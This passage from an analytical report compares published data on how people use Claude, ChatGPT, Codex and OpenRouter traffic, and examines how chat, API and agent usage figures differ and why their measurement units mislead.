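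| Share of sample | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude.ai | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| Coding, API | 44% | 46% | about 50% |
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, API | 28% | 32% | 33% |

The figure of about 50% is calculated from Anthropic's report that coding's share of API traffic had grown by 14% since August, when it was 44%.

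Coding was the largest category on both services. The biggest difference was in education, which made up about 12% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025 but 4% of API records. Arts and media tasks were also more common in chat (8% against 5%), while office and administrative tasks were more common on the API (10% against 8%). By November the office share of API records had risen to 13%. These office tasks included writing sales emails to strangers, sorting incoming mail into labeled folders and building systems for processing invoices. Two other kinds of API work at least doubled their share in the three months to February: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments.

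The two services had fairly similar shares in many occupational categories, which led Anthropic to suggest that what the model can do matters more than the product through which people reach it. That may be right for broad categories, but these are so broad that a student who asks why a loop never ends and a company that has Claude review every code change overnight would both count as coding.

The exact shares also call for some caution because they differ between chapters. For November 2025, Anthropic reports coding as 34% of Claude.ai records and 46% of API records in one chapter, and as 36% and 52% in another. The API's office share rises from 13% to 15% between the same chapters, about the same proportional increase as in its coding share. The second set of figures is probably higher because its total excludes some records, such as those that matched no occupation.

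The February figures also seem inconsistent. Anthropic reported that coding's share of Claude.ai had fallen by 18% since August, which would take it from 36% to about 30%, but also gave the February share as 35%. A change of two or three points between editions is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The evidence for a difference between chat and API is stronger, because the gap was 8 points in August and either 12 or 16 in November.

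### One coding job, many API records

Claude Code makes the API figures harder to interpret. As Anthropic explained in March, the tool splits coding work into smaller API calls, and the classifier labels each call as a distinct task. If a developer asks it to add a password-reset page to a website, one call might look like reading documentation, the next like writing a program, and later ones like testing software or correcting errors. On Claude.ai, the whole job would probably have been one conversation with one label.

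Coding grew as a share of API traffic, but the ten most common tasks rose only from 32% to 33% of records. Anthropic attributes this to the splitting of jobs into separate records, which spread coding work over many task categories. If the index counted whole jobs, API use might look more concentrated.

Splitting also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose coding makes up a share $s$ of all jobs, each coding job takes $c$ calls on average, and every other job takes one call. Coding's share of API records is then

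$$R = \frac{sc}{sc + (1-s)}.$$

To fill half of the records, coding has to make up half of all jobs if $c$ is 1, but only one job in 21 if $c$ is 20. The published editions don't give a value for $c$, so "about 50% of API records" could reflect very different numbers of coding jobs. The figure is a better guide to how many requests the model handles than to how many jobs people give it.

Anthropic can count whole sessions for Claude Code but not for other API customers, so the two can't be compared by session.

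### Automation

In August 2025, 77% of API records were classified as automation and 12% as augmentation, while Claude.ai conversations were split almost evenly between the two. Differences in task mix explain little of this gap. Anthropic compared the two within each O\*NET task and found that automation was more common in 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

Some of the difference probably comes from the unit of count. Task iteration, the largest form of augmentation, takes several rounds, and a single prompt and response shows at most one. If Anthropic split Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labeled each one, many of them would look like plain instructions too. The true difference is probably still large, since much API traffic comes from programs that pass the answer straight to a customer or another system. But nobody has published a comparison of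 the two services using the same unit.

By November 2025, automation had fallen to 45% on Claude.ai, with augmentation at 52%, and remained at about three-quarters on the API. A change of labeling model could have caused the fall on Claude.ai. Anthropic got an automation share of 49% when it labeled the August data with Claude Sonnet 4, and 45% when it relabeled the same data with the older Sonnet 3.7. That difference is as large as the reported fall from August to November, and Anthropic labeled the November data with a third model, Sonnet 4.5. The gap of about 30 points between chat and API is too large to be explained by a change of labeling model.

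The API figure of 75–77% is now out of date. For February 2026, Anthropic reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in API traffic, while augmentation had risen slightly on both services, so a larger share of API records must have fallen into neither group. Claude Code could have caused this, because a call from the middle of a coding job may contain a test result or a file instead of an instruction from a person, and the five interaction patterns don't fit such a call well. If so, the fall in measured automation may partly reflect the spread of agents rather than less automated use.

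### Automated work with less autonomy

Automation describes how little the user takes part in a task. In the January edition, Anthropic introduced a separate measure, autonomy, for how much the model decides. Its example of high automation with low autonomy is "Translate this paragraph into French", where the user hands over the whole task but Claude has few decisions to make.

On average, API users gave Claude less autonomy than Claude.ai users did. Their tasks were also smaller:

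| November 2025 | Claude.ai | First-party API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Directive (task handed over whole) | 32% | 64% |
| Estimated time for a person without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude judged the task successful | 67% | 49% |

Misbehavior could be less common in API traffic than in chat, yet do more harm per incident on average. A program that sends Claude invoices to sort gives it less room for unwanted decisions than a chat user who asks for a business plan does. But if Claude misfiles an invoice, there may be nobody reading the answer who could catch the mistake.

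The lower success rate on the API is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify what they want and correct mistakes over several turns. The sampling may also lower the API figure. If a record contains only step 12 of a 30-step job, it includes no finished result, and the classifier may well label the task unsuccessful. A grader looking for misbehavior in single API exchanges would have the same difficulty, because an action can look harmless or alarming depending on the steps around it.

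Anthropic was also less able to check the API labels against real traffic. For Claude.ai, a researcher labeled a small set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback and compared those labels with the classifiers' answers. For the API, the company used internal and synthetic data. It acknowledges that neither set fully represents the traffic and calls the new measures directionally accurate. That is enough to support a 28-point difference in work use, but smaller differences are open to doubt.

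### Coding's move to the API and the growth of personal use

Anthropic argued in March that coding is moving from Claude.ai to the API, citing coding's growing share of API traffic, the growth of Claude Code, and the falling concentration of tasks on Claude.ai.

It seems very likely that some programmers moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, but as with ChatGPT, the usage shares don't show how many. Each new Claude Code job adds many coding records to the API data, even if its user never programmed on Claude.ai. Coding's share of chat can also fall without any programmers leaving, if new users come for other purposes.

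There is good evidence that more casual users were joining Claude.ai. Personal use rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, as questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance became more common. Sign-ups also increased from around February. Among the newest users, 44% of conversations were personal, compared with 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier.

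Coursework's share fell from 19% to 12% over the same three months. Personal use rose by the same amount, so work must have stayed at about 46%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks, when students in some countries had no classes. Some of the rise in personal use may therefore also have been seasonal, since fewer coursework conversations would raise the share of every other use.

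Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who perform it. The average task value on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November and February, mostly because simple factual questions became more common and coding became less common. On the API, the average task value has risen since the first API data.

It's unclear whether personal use has kept growing. In June, the personal share was around 35% on weekdays and just under half at weekends, which averages to no more than about 39% unless people use Claude more on a weekend day than on a weekday. That is lower than February's 42%, but the June figures include Cowork, which people use mainly for office tasks. Including it could lower the personal share even if personal use of ordinary chat was still rising.

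### Why Claude Code sessions show more autonomy

For the June edition, Anthropic used a classifier to sort each conversation's main output, which it calls an artifact, into one of more than 30 types. About 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an artifact. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and other technical work made up about a sixth. In February, a much larger share of Claude.ai conversations (35%) matched computing occupations, but that figure measures tasks rather than outputs. Someone who asks why a database is slow is doing a programmer's task but may receive only an explanation.

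Anthropic then compared autonomy in Claude Code with that in chat and Cowork. It rated autonomy from 1, where Claude makes none of the decisions, to 5, which it labels "extreme". Translations and calculations scored lowest, and work with many possible solutions, such as building an app or a game, scored highest. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork sessions, and they scored higher for 26 of the 31 output types compared. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

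The 0.37-point difference between products, on a scale of 1 to 5, is several times the difference between two very different topics on Claude.ai. In the January edition, requests for software development and for help with everyday life both scored about 3.5, close to the overall average of 3.4.

The average could differ between products because people delegate more of the decisions for the same output, or because they ask for different outputs. Let $s_k$ be the share of sessions that produce output $k$ and $a_k$ their average autonomy, with $C$ for Claude Code and $H$ for chat and Cowork. A standard way to separate the two causes is

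$$\bar a_C - \bar a_H = \sum_k \frac{s_{kC}+s_{kH}}{2}\,(a_{kC}-a_{kH}) \;+\; \sum_k (s_{kC}-s_{kH})\,\frac{a_{kC}+a_{kH}}{2}.$$

The first sum is the part due to delegation, and the second is the part due to the mix of outputs.

In an invented example, 70% of chat conversations produce explanations, with an autonomy score of 2.0, and 30% produce apps, with a score of 3.0, so the average is 2.3. In the coding tool, the split is 50–50 and the scores are 2.4 and 3.4, so the average is 2.9. Each type of output scores 0.4 higher in the coding tool, which accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point difference between the averages. The other 0.2 arises because the coding tool produces a larger share of apps, which score higher than explanations.

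Anthropic's result has the same proportions. About two-thirds of the 0.37 points (roughly 0.25) comes from people delegating more when they ask for the same kind of output, and the rest (roughly 0.12) comes from the different mix of outputs. Anthropic gives blog posts as an example of greater delegation. The requests are similar, but a post typically takes 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code.

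The difference could also come from the model. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time of the March edition, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic therefore compared conversations that used the same model. Among those served by Sonnet, a cheaper class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

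That seems reasonable, but the check holds only the model fixed. People choose models to suit their tasks. In the February data, Opus's share of API use rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, compared with 1.5 points on Claude.ai. Comparing only Sonnet sessions therefore also changes which tasks are compared. The users differ as well, and someone who installs a coding agent may delegate more in any product. The 0.26 points still include differences in the mix of outputs, so they are not the same as the delegation part of the gap, which happens to be almost the same size.

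The delegation part may also include differences in the work itself. The categories are broad, so a small script requested in chat and a large one that Claude Code builds within a company's software could have the same label. If larger jobs involve more decisions, the calculation would count some of those extra decisions as greater delegation. In January, Anthropic noted a similar problem with O\*NET, where "debugging" could mean fixing a small error or reorganizing an entire codebase. Pooling Cowork with chat probably has the opposite effect, because Cowork is also agentic and Claude Code might differ more from chat alone.

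Even with these uncertainties, the result is a problem for reweighting a chat misbehavior rate by task. Giving chat the same mix of outputs as Claude Code would remove only about a third of the difference in autonomy between the two. If a model misbehaves more often when it makes more of the decisions, the reweighted rate would still be too low for Claude Code.

### Traffic outside the index

The index leaves out cloud resellers such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex, as PPC Land notes in its coverage of the March edition. The published figures don't show whether those resellers' customers use Claude for the same work as the users the index covers.

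The September edition also left out about half of first-party API traffic. Since 44% of the sampled half was coding, the share for all first-party API traffic could have been anywhere from 22% to 72%, though values near either end are unlikely. Anthropic says the analysis is consistent with its terms, policies and contractual agreements. Some customers' contracts may forbid this kind of analysis, which would explain the omission, but Anthropic doesn't give that as the reason.

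The September and January comparisons, at least, leave out chat on company accounts because their Claude.ai samples came from individual plans. Anthropic called its January API sample "enterprise data", but that doesn't mean it includes employees' chats on an Enterprise plan.

The September chat sample also left out conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as possible safety violations. A cluster of similar requests had to include at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts to be reported, a much higher privacy threshold than Anthropic set for O\*NET tasks. An unusual agent run by a single company would therefore not appear as its own cluster, even if it made thousands of requests a day.

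## OpenAI's data on Codex and enterprise customers

OpenAI covers chat, API and coding-agent traffic in several publications, whereas Anthropic reports on all three in a single index. Signals covers individual ChatGPT accounts. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a June 2026 paper by Johnston and colleagues, is the main source on Codex, and two publications from August 2026 cover business customers. By mid-2026, organizations got most of their output from Codex, although most of their members who used ChatGPT or Codex still used only ChatGPT.

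### Who the Codex study covers

Johnston and colleagues compare people with individual accounts, people with organizational accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI sets no limit on how much AI its staff use and trains them to use Codex, and many work close to the systems. The researchers don't consider the staff typical, but think their habits may show what agent use will look like elsewhere once there are fewer obstacles. That seems plausible for software companies, but it's less clear for hospitals, which can't easily give an agent free access to their records.

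The researchers drew a different sample for each question. They estimated growth from 3% of users, and the mix of tasks from 4% of individual and organizational users. They estimated the length of tasks from 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data. Results by occupation come from firms with good records of job titles, where the median firm had titles for 84.2% of its workers.

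Language models did most of the labeling. One classifier sorted requests by the kind of person likely to make them (a developer, another knowledge worker or a personal user), and each user was given the label their requests received most often over 30 days. In a check on a small sample of employees, the classifier labeled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as other knowledge workers. These employees probably have clearer roles than, for example, a student who writes code as a hobby.

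A second classifier assigned each request a task type based on the result the user wanted, regardless of which tools Codex used. The paper defines these labels but doesn't report how accurate they are, so small differences between task types don't mean much.

### User shares and token shares

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Codex's size by then depends on the measure. The first two columns of figures below come from Johnston and colleagues and cover the 28 days before June 11. The last column is calculated from the other two.

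| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex output per Codex user, relative to ChatGPT output per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% | at least 20 times |
| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 10 times |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% | about 500 times |

If a share $u$ of active users used Codex, and Codex produced a share $T$ of the output tokens, the ratio in the last column is

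$$\frac{T/u}{1-T}.$$

Both measures can be right because people who use Codex get far more output from it than the average user gets from ChatGPT. The ratio for OpenAI's staff is so high partly because they have almost stopped using ChatGPT for work. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that agents also produce more output per job because they carry out longer tasks with many steps, so the token share reflects both how often people use Codex and how much it produces each time.

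A company deciding how many employees to train in supervising agents would want the user share, while one estimating how much text and code it would have to monitor would want the token share. Weighting a misbehavior rate per turn would instead require Codex's share of turns, which the paper doesn't give.

Codex's share of output tokens depends on how it is calculated. Among engineers with organizational accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average of the engineers' individual shares was only 26.8%. If 26.8% of engineers used only Codex and the rest used only ChatGPT, the Codex users would have to generate about 20 times as much output per person to produce both figures. Among legal staff, Codex produced 17.6% of all output tokens, but the average individual share was 1.9%.

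These shares can change within months, so a traffic mix measured in one quarter may be badly out of date by the next. The average engineer's 26.8% was five times the figure at the start of the year. At OpenAI, Codex's share in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero in January and about 20% in early April, then rose to about 75% within a month.

### Tool use in both products

Codex calls an external tool in 60.3% of turns, compared with 21.9% for ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues treat tool calls as only a rough sign of agency, partly because some agentic work needs few tools.

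ChatGPT's lower percentage doesn't mean that it has fewer tool-using turns. If Codex accounts for a share $c$ of all turns in the two products, its share of the turns that use tools is

$$\frac{0.603\,c}{0.603\,c + 0.219\,(1-c)},$$

which is more than half only if $c$ is above about 27%. With fewer than 1% of individual users on Codex, its share of their turns is probably well below that. Most tool-using turns on individual accounts may therefore take place in ChatGPT. Chat logs should include plenty of tool use, then, although one web search gives a model much less opportunity to do damage than an afternoon of editing files.

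### What people delegate to Codex

Most Codex work involves software, but much of it isn't writing new code. The most common task types across the three groups include writing code, explaining existing code, testing it, and "engineering operations", which covers jobs such as managing code repositories, releasing software and configuring servers. Another common type, application management, includes setting up Codex itself and operating websites for the user. Some of these tasks can cause harm directly; for example, an agent that misconfigures a server may take a service offline. A wrong answer in chat usually causes no harm until somebody acts on it.

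Organizational users concentrate more on coding, while OpenAI's staff do more research and more business tasks such as recruiting and sales. Developers make up roughly two-thirds of organizational Codex users and about six in ten individual ones, based on adding up the user categories that Johnston and colleagues publish. On individual ChatGPT accounts, technical help makes up less than 5% of messages. The Codex figures are shares of users and the ChatGPT figure is a share of messages, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

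GPT-5 mini estimated how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. By these estimates, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request worth an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

Part of this rise could simply come from people making more requests, since every request is another chance to pass the threshold. Suppose that all users are alike, that each makes $m$ requests a month, and that each request has a probability $p$ of being long enough. The share of users with at least one such request is then

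$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

If $p$ stayed the same, $m$ would have to grow by a factor of 2.8 to produce the one-hour result, which is quite possible. To produce the eight-hour result, $m$ would have to grow by a factor of about 14. Real users differ a lot, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that very long requests did become more common.

The time estimates are also rough. The researchers tested them on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This suggests the model can distinguish short problems from long ones, but contest problems are self-contained and fast solvers don't spend days on them. The test is therefore weak evidence that a request labeled "eight hours" would take someone a full working day.

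The first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. People seem to hand over the main job first and ask for corrections afterward. A study that graded only the last turn of each thread would therefore miss many of the largest jobs.

Running several agents at once was still uncommon outside OpenAI. In the week before June 11, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of organizational users never ran two agents at the same time, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. The median staff member's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, the total was recently about 71 hours a day, equal to three agents working around the clock, and nobody could read everything that agents do in that time. These totals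 exclude non-interactive turns, such as those started by a batch script, so they miss some of the most automated use.

The share of active Codex users who invoked a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a particular task, rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Wider use of skills could complicate misbehavior counts, because a badly written skill may cause the same failure each time someone uses it, and these repeated failures would be less informative than the same number of unrelated ones.

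### Enterprise Signals

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published on August 12, 2026, is part of a recurring series on the company's business customers. In June, Codex produced 64% of these customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens. The Codex paper reports a similar figure, 63.3%, but both come from OpenAI's own records for about the same period, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. In late November 2026, the *Enterprise signals* page still showed the June figures.

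In a sample of more than 10 million messages, OpenAI found that writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of agentic messages. The difference also appeared among people in non-technical jobs. System or agent operations accounted for 32% of agentic messages in recruiting and 26% in sales, while coding accounted for almost 60% in design. The page doesn't define "system or agent operations", but they may resemble the application management and engineering operations in the Codex paper.

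A user's occupation is therefore not enough to predict what they ask an agent to do. A recruiter might use ChatGPT to write to a candidate and Codex to connect the applicant database to a calendar. Much of the difference between chat and agent requests would remain even if both kinds of traffic had the same mix of occupations.

OpenAI reported that the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers had grown 108-fold since February in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 5-fold in engineering. It doesn't give the starting numbers, so these figures don't show which departments added the most users. For example, growth from 10 lawyers to 1,080 would add far fewer users than growth from 10,000 engineers to 50,000.

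Much of the August edition concerns what OpenAI calls frontier firms, the 10% of customers with the most output tokens per active user. In June, they generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as firms near the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. The spring edition, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, put the gap at 3.5 times, but it compared firms at the 95th percentile and counted per worker, so its figure can't be compared with these.

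In the spring edition, the number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, so comparing message counts alone would have missed most of it. OpenAI doesn't describe the calculation, but if it split the gap on a logarithmic scale, frontier firms sent about 1.6 times as many messages per worker and got about 2.2 times as many tokens per message.

Industry rankings also differ by product. According to OpenAI, arts and entertainment led in ChatGPT adoption, manufacturing in the intensity of ChatGPT use, and professional and scientific services in both Codex adoption and API intensity. A sample of ChatGPT Enterprise messages could therefore overrepresent manufacturers compared with a sample of API requests, though the rankings don't show by how much. OpenAI also writes that manufacturing came last in Codex and API intensity, but its table seems to put construction last in both.

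### How organizations use ChatGPT

OpenAI released the research paper *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) alongside Enterprise Signals. The paper is about ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan that organizations buy and manage for their staff. It covers organizations that adopted the plan between January 2024 and March 2026, and leaves out the API, personal accounts and other plans, including Business. Aaron Chatterji also led the 2025 study of individual ChatGPT users.

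For results by occupation, the researchers looked at each organization's use 26 weeks after it adopted the plan. This sample contains 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages. The sample for task types is smaller, with 973 organizations and 8.7 million messages, because the task classifier's labels begin on October 30, 2025. Only organizations that adopted the plan between about May and September 2025 reached their 26th week between that date and the end of March 2026. The task results therefore describe only these organizations, about six months after adoption, and companies that began in early 2024 may use ChatGPT differently.

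Chatterji and colleagues found that enterprise output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output tokens from organizations that already had the enterprise plan in June 2025 grew about fourfold, so these customers accounted for roughly half of the total growth.

In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with "technical digital" work, which the paper's list of 60 task types classes as how-to guidance, separate from its four coding labels. These two categories and message drafting also accounted for large shares of all messages. Many users asked for help with legal, financial and market-research tasks, but these made up fewer messages. Industries differed more in which tasks people tried at least once than in which tasks made up most of their messages.

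Use extended beyond technical staff. At the average organization, engineers and other technical practitioners made up about 11% of weekly users, and executives and partners about 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. The researchers don't know how many people work in each role, so they can't say which roles are most likely to use ChatGPT at all. Many users are also unclassified because their job titles are missing.

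Buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise aren't typical firms either. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies that the researchers couldn't match to an account. TechInformed contrasts the paper with a nationally representative US survey, in which nearly 60% of firms using AI used it in only one to three business functions. The broad use at OpenAI's enterprise customers may therefore be unusual, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the survey counts functions within firms and the paper counts users' tasks.

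The paper and Enterprise Signals seem to conflict on Codex. Chatterji and colleagues write that ChatGPT accounted for the overwhelming majority of enterprise use in their study period, which ended in March 2026, but Enterprise Signals puts Codex at 64% of tokens in June. Both can be true if Codex grew fast enough. If it produced 20% of tokens in March, its output would have had to grow sevenfold relative to ChatGPT's in three months. That is fast, but the change in OpenAI's own legal and recruiting departments that spring was even faster. The two publications may also cover somewhat different customers.

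The paper's task results describe messages to ChatGPT, so they are good evidence of how employees use enterprise chat, but not of what the same organizations now delegate to agents.

### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI sells the products it measures, and its August announcement is also marketing. In *From assistance to execution*, the company advises business leaders to extend agents beyond engineering and offers enterprise customers a benchmark against frontier firms. Frontier firms are those that generate more tokens per user, so a firm that does the same work with fewer tokens ranks lower. OpenAI acknowledges that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value and that a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

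Both research papers have academic coauthors, but David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton worked on them as paid contractors for OpenAI. The enterprise paper gives token growth relative to June 2025 instead of in absolute numbers, and it uses a random sample of public-company accounts to avoid revealing sensitive business information. Such limits are normal for company data, but they mean outsiders can't check the results or work out how large Codex, ChatGPT and the API are relative to one another.

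This calls for more caution about the interpretation, especially the suggestion that firms using more tokens are ahead of the rest, but it isn't a strong reason to doubt the basic token shares.

### The missing API data

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any study that describes its sample of API requests and labels them by task. The closest is OpenAI's December report, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which ranks the most common API uses in three industries.

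| Rank | Technology | Professional services | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistants and search within apps | Coding and developer tools | Customer support |
| 2 | Agentic workflow automation | Content and creative work | Coding and developer tools |
| 3 | Coding and developer tools | Assistants and search within apps | Agentic workflow automation |
| 4 | Customer support | Customer support | Assistants and search within apps |
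| 5 | Data analysis, summaries and extraction | Agentic workflow automation | Data analysis, summaries and extraction |

OpenAI adds that customer service and content generation together make up about 20% of API activity. It doesn't say whether "activity" means requests, tokens or spending, and it gives no sample size or method for the rankings. The spring 2026 edition of the enterprise series lists coding tools, customer support and assistants within apps as API uses, but gives no shares for them.

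These categories would be hard to match to the ones in chat studies even if they came with percentages, because most of them name the kind of product a customer has built rather than the task the model performs. An assistant inside a tax program might explain a rule, fill in a form or calculate a refund, and each would have a different label in a study of ChatGPT messages.

A few customers could also dominate the figures. By December 2025, more than 9,000 organizations had each processed over 10 billion tokens, and nearly 200 had each passed a trillion. If API use were measured in tokens, one large customer automating its help desk might noticeably change the mix of tasks. To compare its API with ChatGPT, OpenAI would need to label requests from both with the same task categories. It would also need to report how many customers the API sample includes and how much of the sample comes from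 the largest ones.

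## API traffic counted by token and by agent action

Two other studies show more about what API traffic contains than OpenAI's publications do. One counts tokens sent through a company that forwards requests to many developers' models, and the other counts individual actions by agents built on Claude. Programming makes up about half of the total in both, but counting tokens or actions gives a long job far more weight than a short one.

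### OpenRouter's sample and labels

A router lets software call models from many companies through one API. The developer picks a model, and the router forwards each request to a provider that runs it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an economics paper, explains that the router OpenRouter can choose among providers of the same model by response time, price or throughput. Developers can also name a fallback model.

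*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens. It analyzes request records, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records include the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool, but not the text.

The topic labels come from a much smaller sample, about 0.25% of prompts. OpenRouter's software passes up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google text classifier, which returns categories, such as programming or roleplaying games, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers excluded labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest under broader headings.

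A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, while programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so the classifier receives about 1% of such a prompt. Many apps begin every prompt with the same instructions. If those instructions fill the first 1,000 characters, the label describes the app instead of the task, and a coding agent's request to draft a cover letter could count as programming.

The labels also cover only users who let OpenRouter analyze their prompts in exchange for a discount, which companies with confidential data have good reason to refuse. Most of the results omit prompts that fit no category, so a category's published share may be higher than its share of all traffic.

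### Programming by tokens and by requests

Programming rose from about 11% of tokens to more than 50% by November 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues date the lower figure to "early 2025", but their labels begin in May, so the increase took about six months. Conffab's *State of AI* (2025), which reproduces part of the study, also describes the chart as running from May to November.

Some of programming's share of tokens may have come from a promotion. The AI company xAI made one or more of its models free for a time, and for most of the period programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens its models handled on OpenRouter. The study leaves xAI out of its comparison of programming providers for this reason, but doesn't mention a similar adjustment to programming's overall share.

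Half of the tokens is also much more than half of the requests. If programming makes up a share $T$ of tokens, and its requests are $L$ times as long as other requests on average, its share of requests is

$$\frac{T}{T + L\,(1-T)}.$$

The study reports that programming prompts are three to four times as long as "general-purpose" ones. With $T$ at 0.5, programming would then account for 20–25% of requests. But the accompanying chart compares programming with all requests, including programming, which would make the share about 13–17%.

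Roughly 94% of the tokens in an average request are now input. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. OpenAI's figures for Codex, by contrast, include only output tokens.

Counting input tokens gives agents extra weight, because an agent's software usually resends the earlier steps with each new request. Suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt, adds 500 tokens at each step and makes 60 requests. Its last prompt is 34,500 tokens, but the 60 prompts add up to about 1.2 million.

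### Roleplay over the API

The second large category is roleplay, in which the model plays a character or helps tell a story. It made up about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while programming made up 15–20%. Across all models, the classifier put nearly 60% of roleplay tokens in its category for roleplaying games and about 15% in its adult category.

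Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so roleplay on these models alone made up roughly 17% of the platform's total. Proprietary models handled 42% of roleplay tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay partly because they often have fewer content filters.

A good deal of API traffic is conversation. Someone who talks to a fictional character in a small company's app is chatting much as a ChatGPT user does, but the app sends the messages to the model through the API, along with the developer's instructions.

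The mix of uses also depends heavily on the model. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's models handled on OpenRouter, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the tokens for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. OpenRouter's overall mix is therefore a poor basis for weighting any one model's misbehavior rate.

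### Tool use and growth since the study

Aubakirova and colleagues measured tool use as the share of tokens in requests that ended with a tool call. This share rose over the period. The measure leaves out requests in which the model had tools but didn't use them. It also misses the last request of a typical agent job, in which the model writes its answer, so it understates how many tokens agents use.

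The published figures don't establish the study's further conclusion that the median request is part of an agent-like loop. They are averages and shares of tokens, and a minority of very long requests can raise both while the median request remains a short question. Models trained to reason before answering now handle more than half of tokens, but this is also weak evidence, since people can ask such a model a single question.

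In late August 2026, the study's web page still carried the December 2025 edition by Aubakirova and colleagues. OpenRouter (2026) had announced in May that weekly traffic had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens in six months. At the new rate, four weeks of traffic contained about as many tokens as the whole study covered.

Agents probably account for much of this growth. The Business Times' *Stripe clinches over US$7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* attributes OpenRouter's growth mainly to developers who try different models while building agentic features. In April 2026, an agent called OpenClaw topped OpenRouter's public app rankings, which list only apps that agree to appear.

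The mix of models has also changed, although the evidence is weaker. In the investor-research note *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund puts Chinese open-weight models at more than half of usage by mid-2026, up from "a small fraction" in March. The March figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where these models had already reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Even if that figure is wrong, the November 2025 shares are probably out of date.

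### How typical OpenRouter's customers are

OpenRouter gives a partial view of large-scale use, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section, though they also call it a representative lens. *Demand for LLMs* reports that OpenRouter's calls come disproportionately from programming apps and apps with character personas, and that some popular apps, such as the code editor Cursor, don't appear in its data. Programming and roleplay may therefore lead the rankings partly because those kinds of apps tend to use a router.

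Router customers may also care more about price than other API customers do. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter gained traction mainly as a gateway to open-weight models, which are often cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues found little sign of price sensitivity in their data, where a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, which hides much of the effect of price.

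*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin et al., 2025) estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, so a 10% price cut would increase use by a little over 10%. If customers respond that strongly, a discount or free trial could noticeably change the mix of tasks on the platform.

The OpenRouter study doesn't cover companies that buy directly from a model's developer, and they are a large part of the market. By December 2025, nearly 200 OpenAI customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens. Their combined total was close to twice the 100 trillion or more tokens in the OpenRouter study, though perhaps over a longer period. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, which reduces their need for a router.

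The publishers also have a commercial interest. The study's lead author, Malika Aubakirova, worked at Andreessen Horowitz, which OpenRouter listed among its existing investors in May 2026. That interest matters most for the conclusion that no single model dominates and that customers want several, because this is also an argument for using a router. The token counts leave less room for interpretation because they come from request logs. They are good evidence of what passes through OpenRouter, but not of the whole API market.

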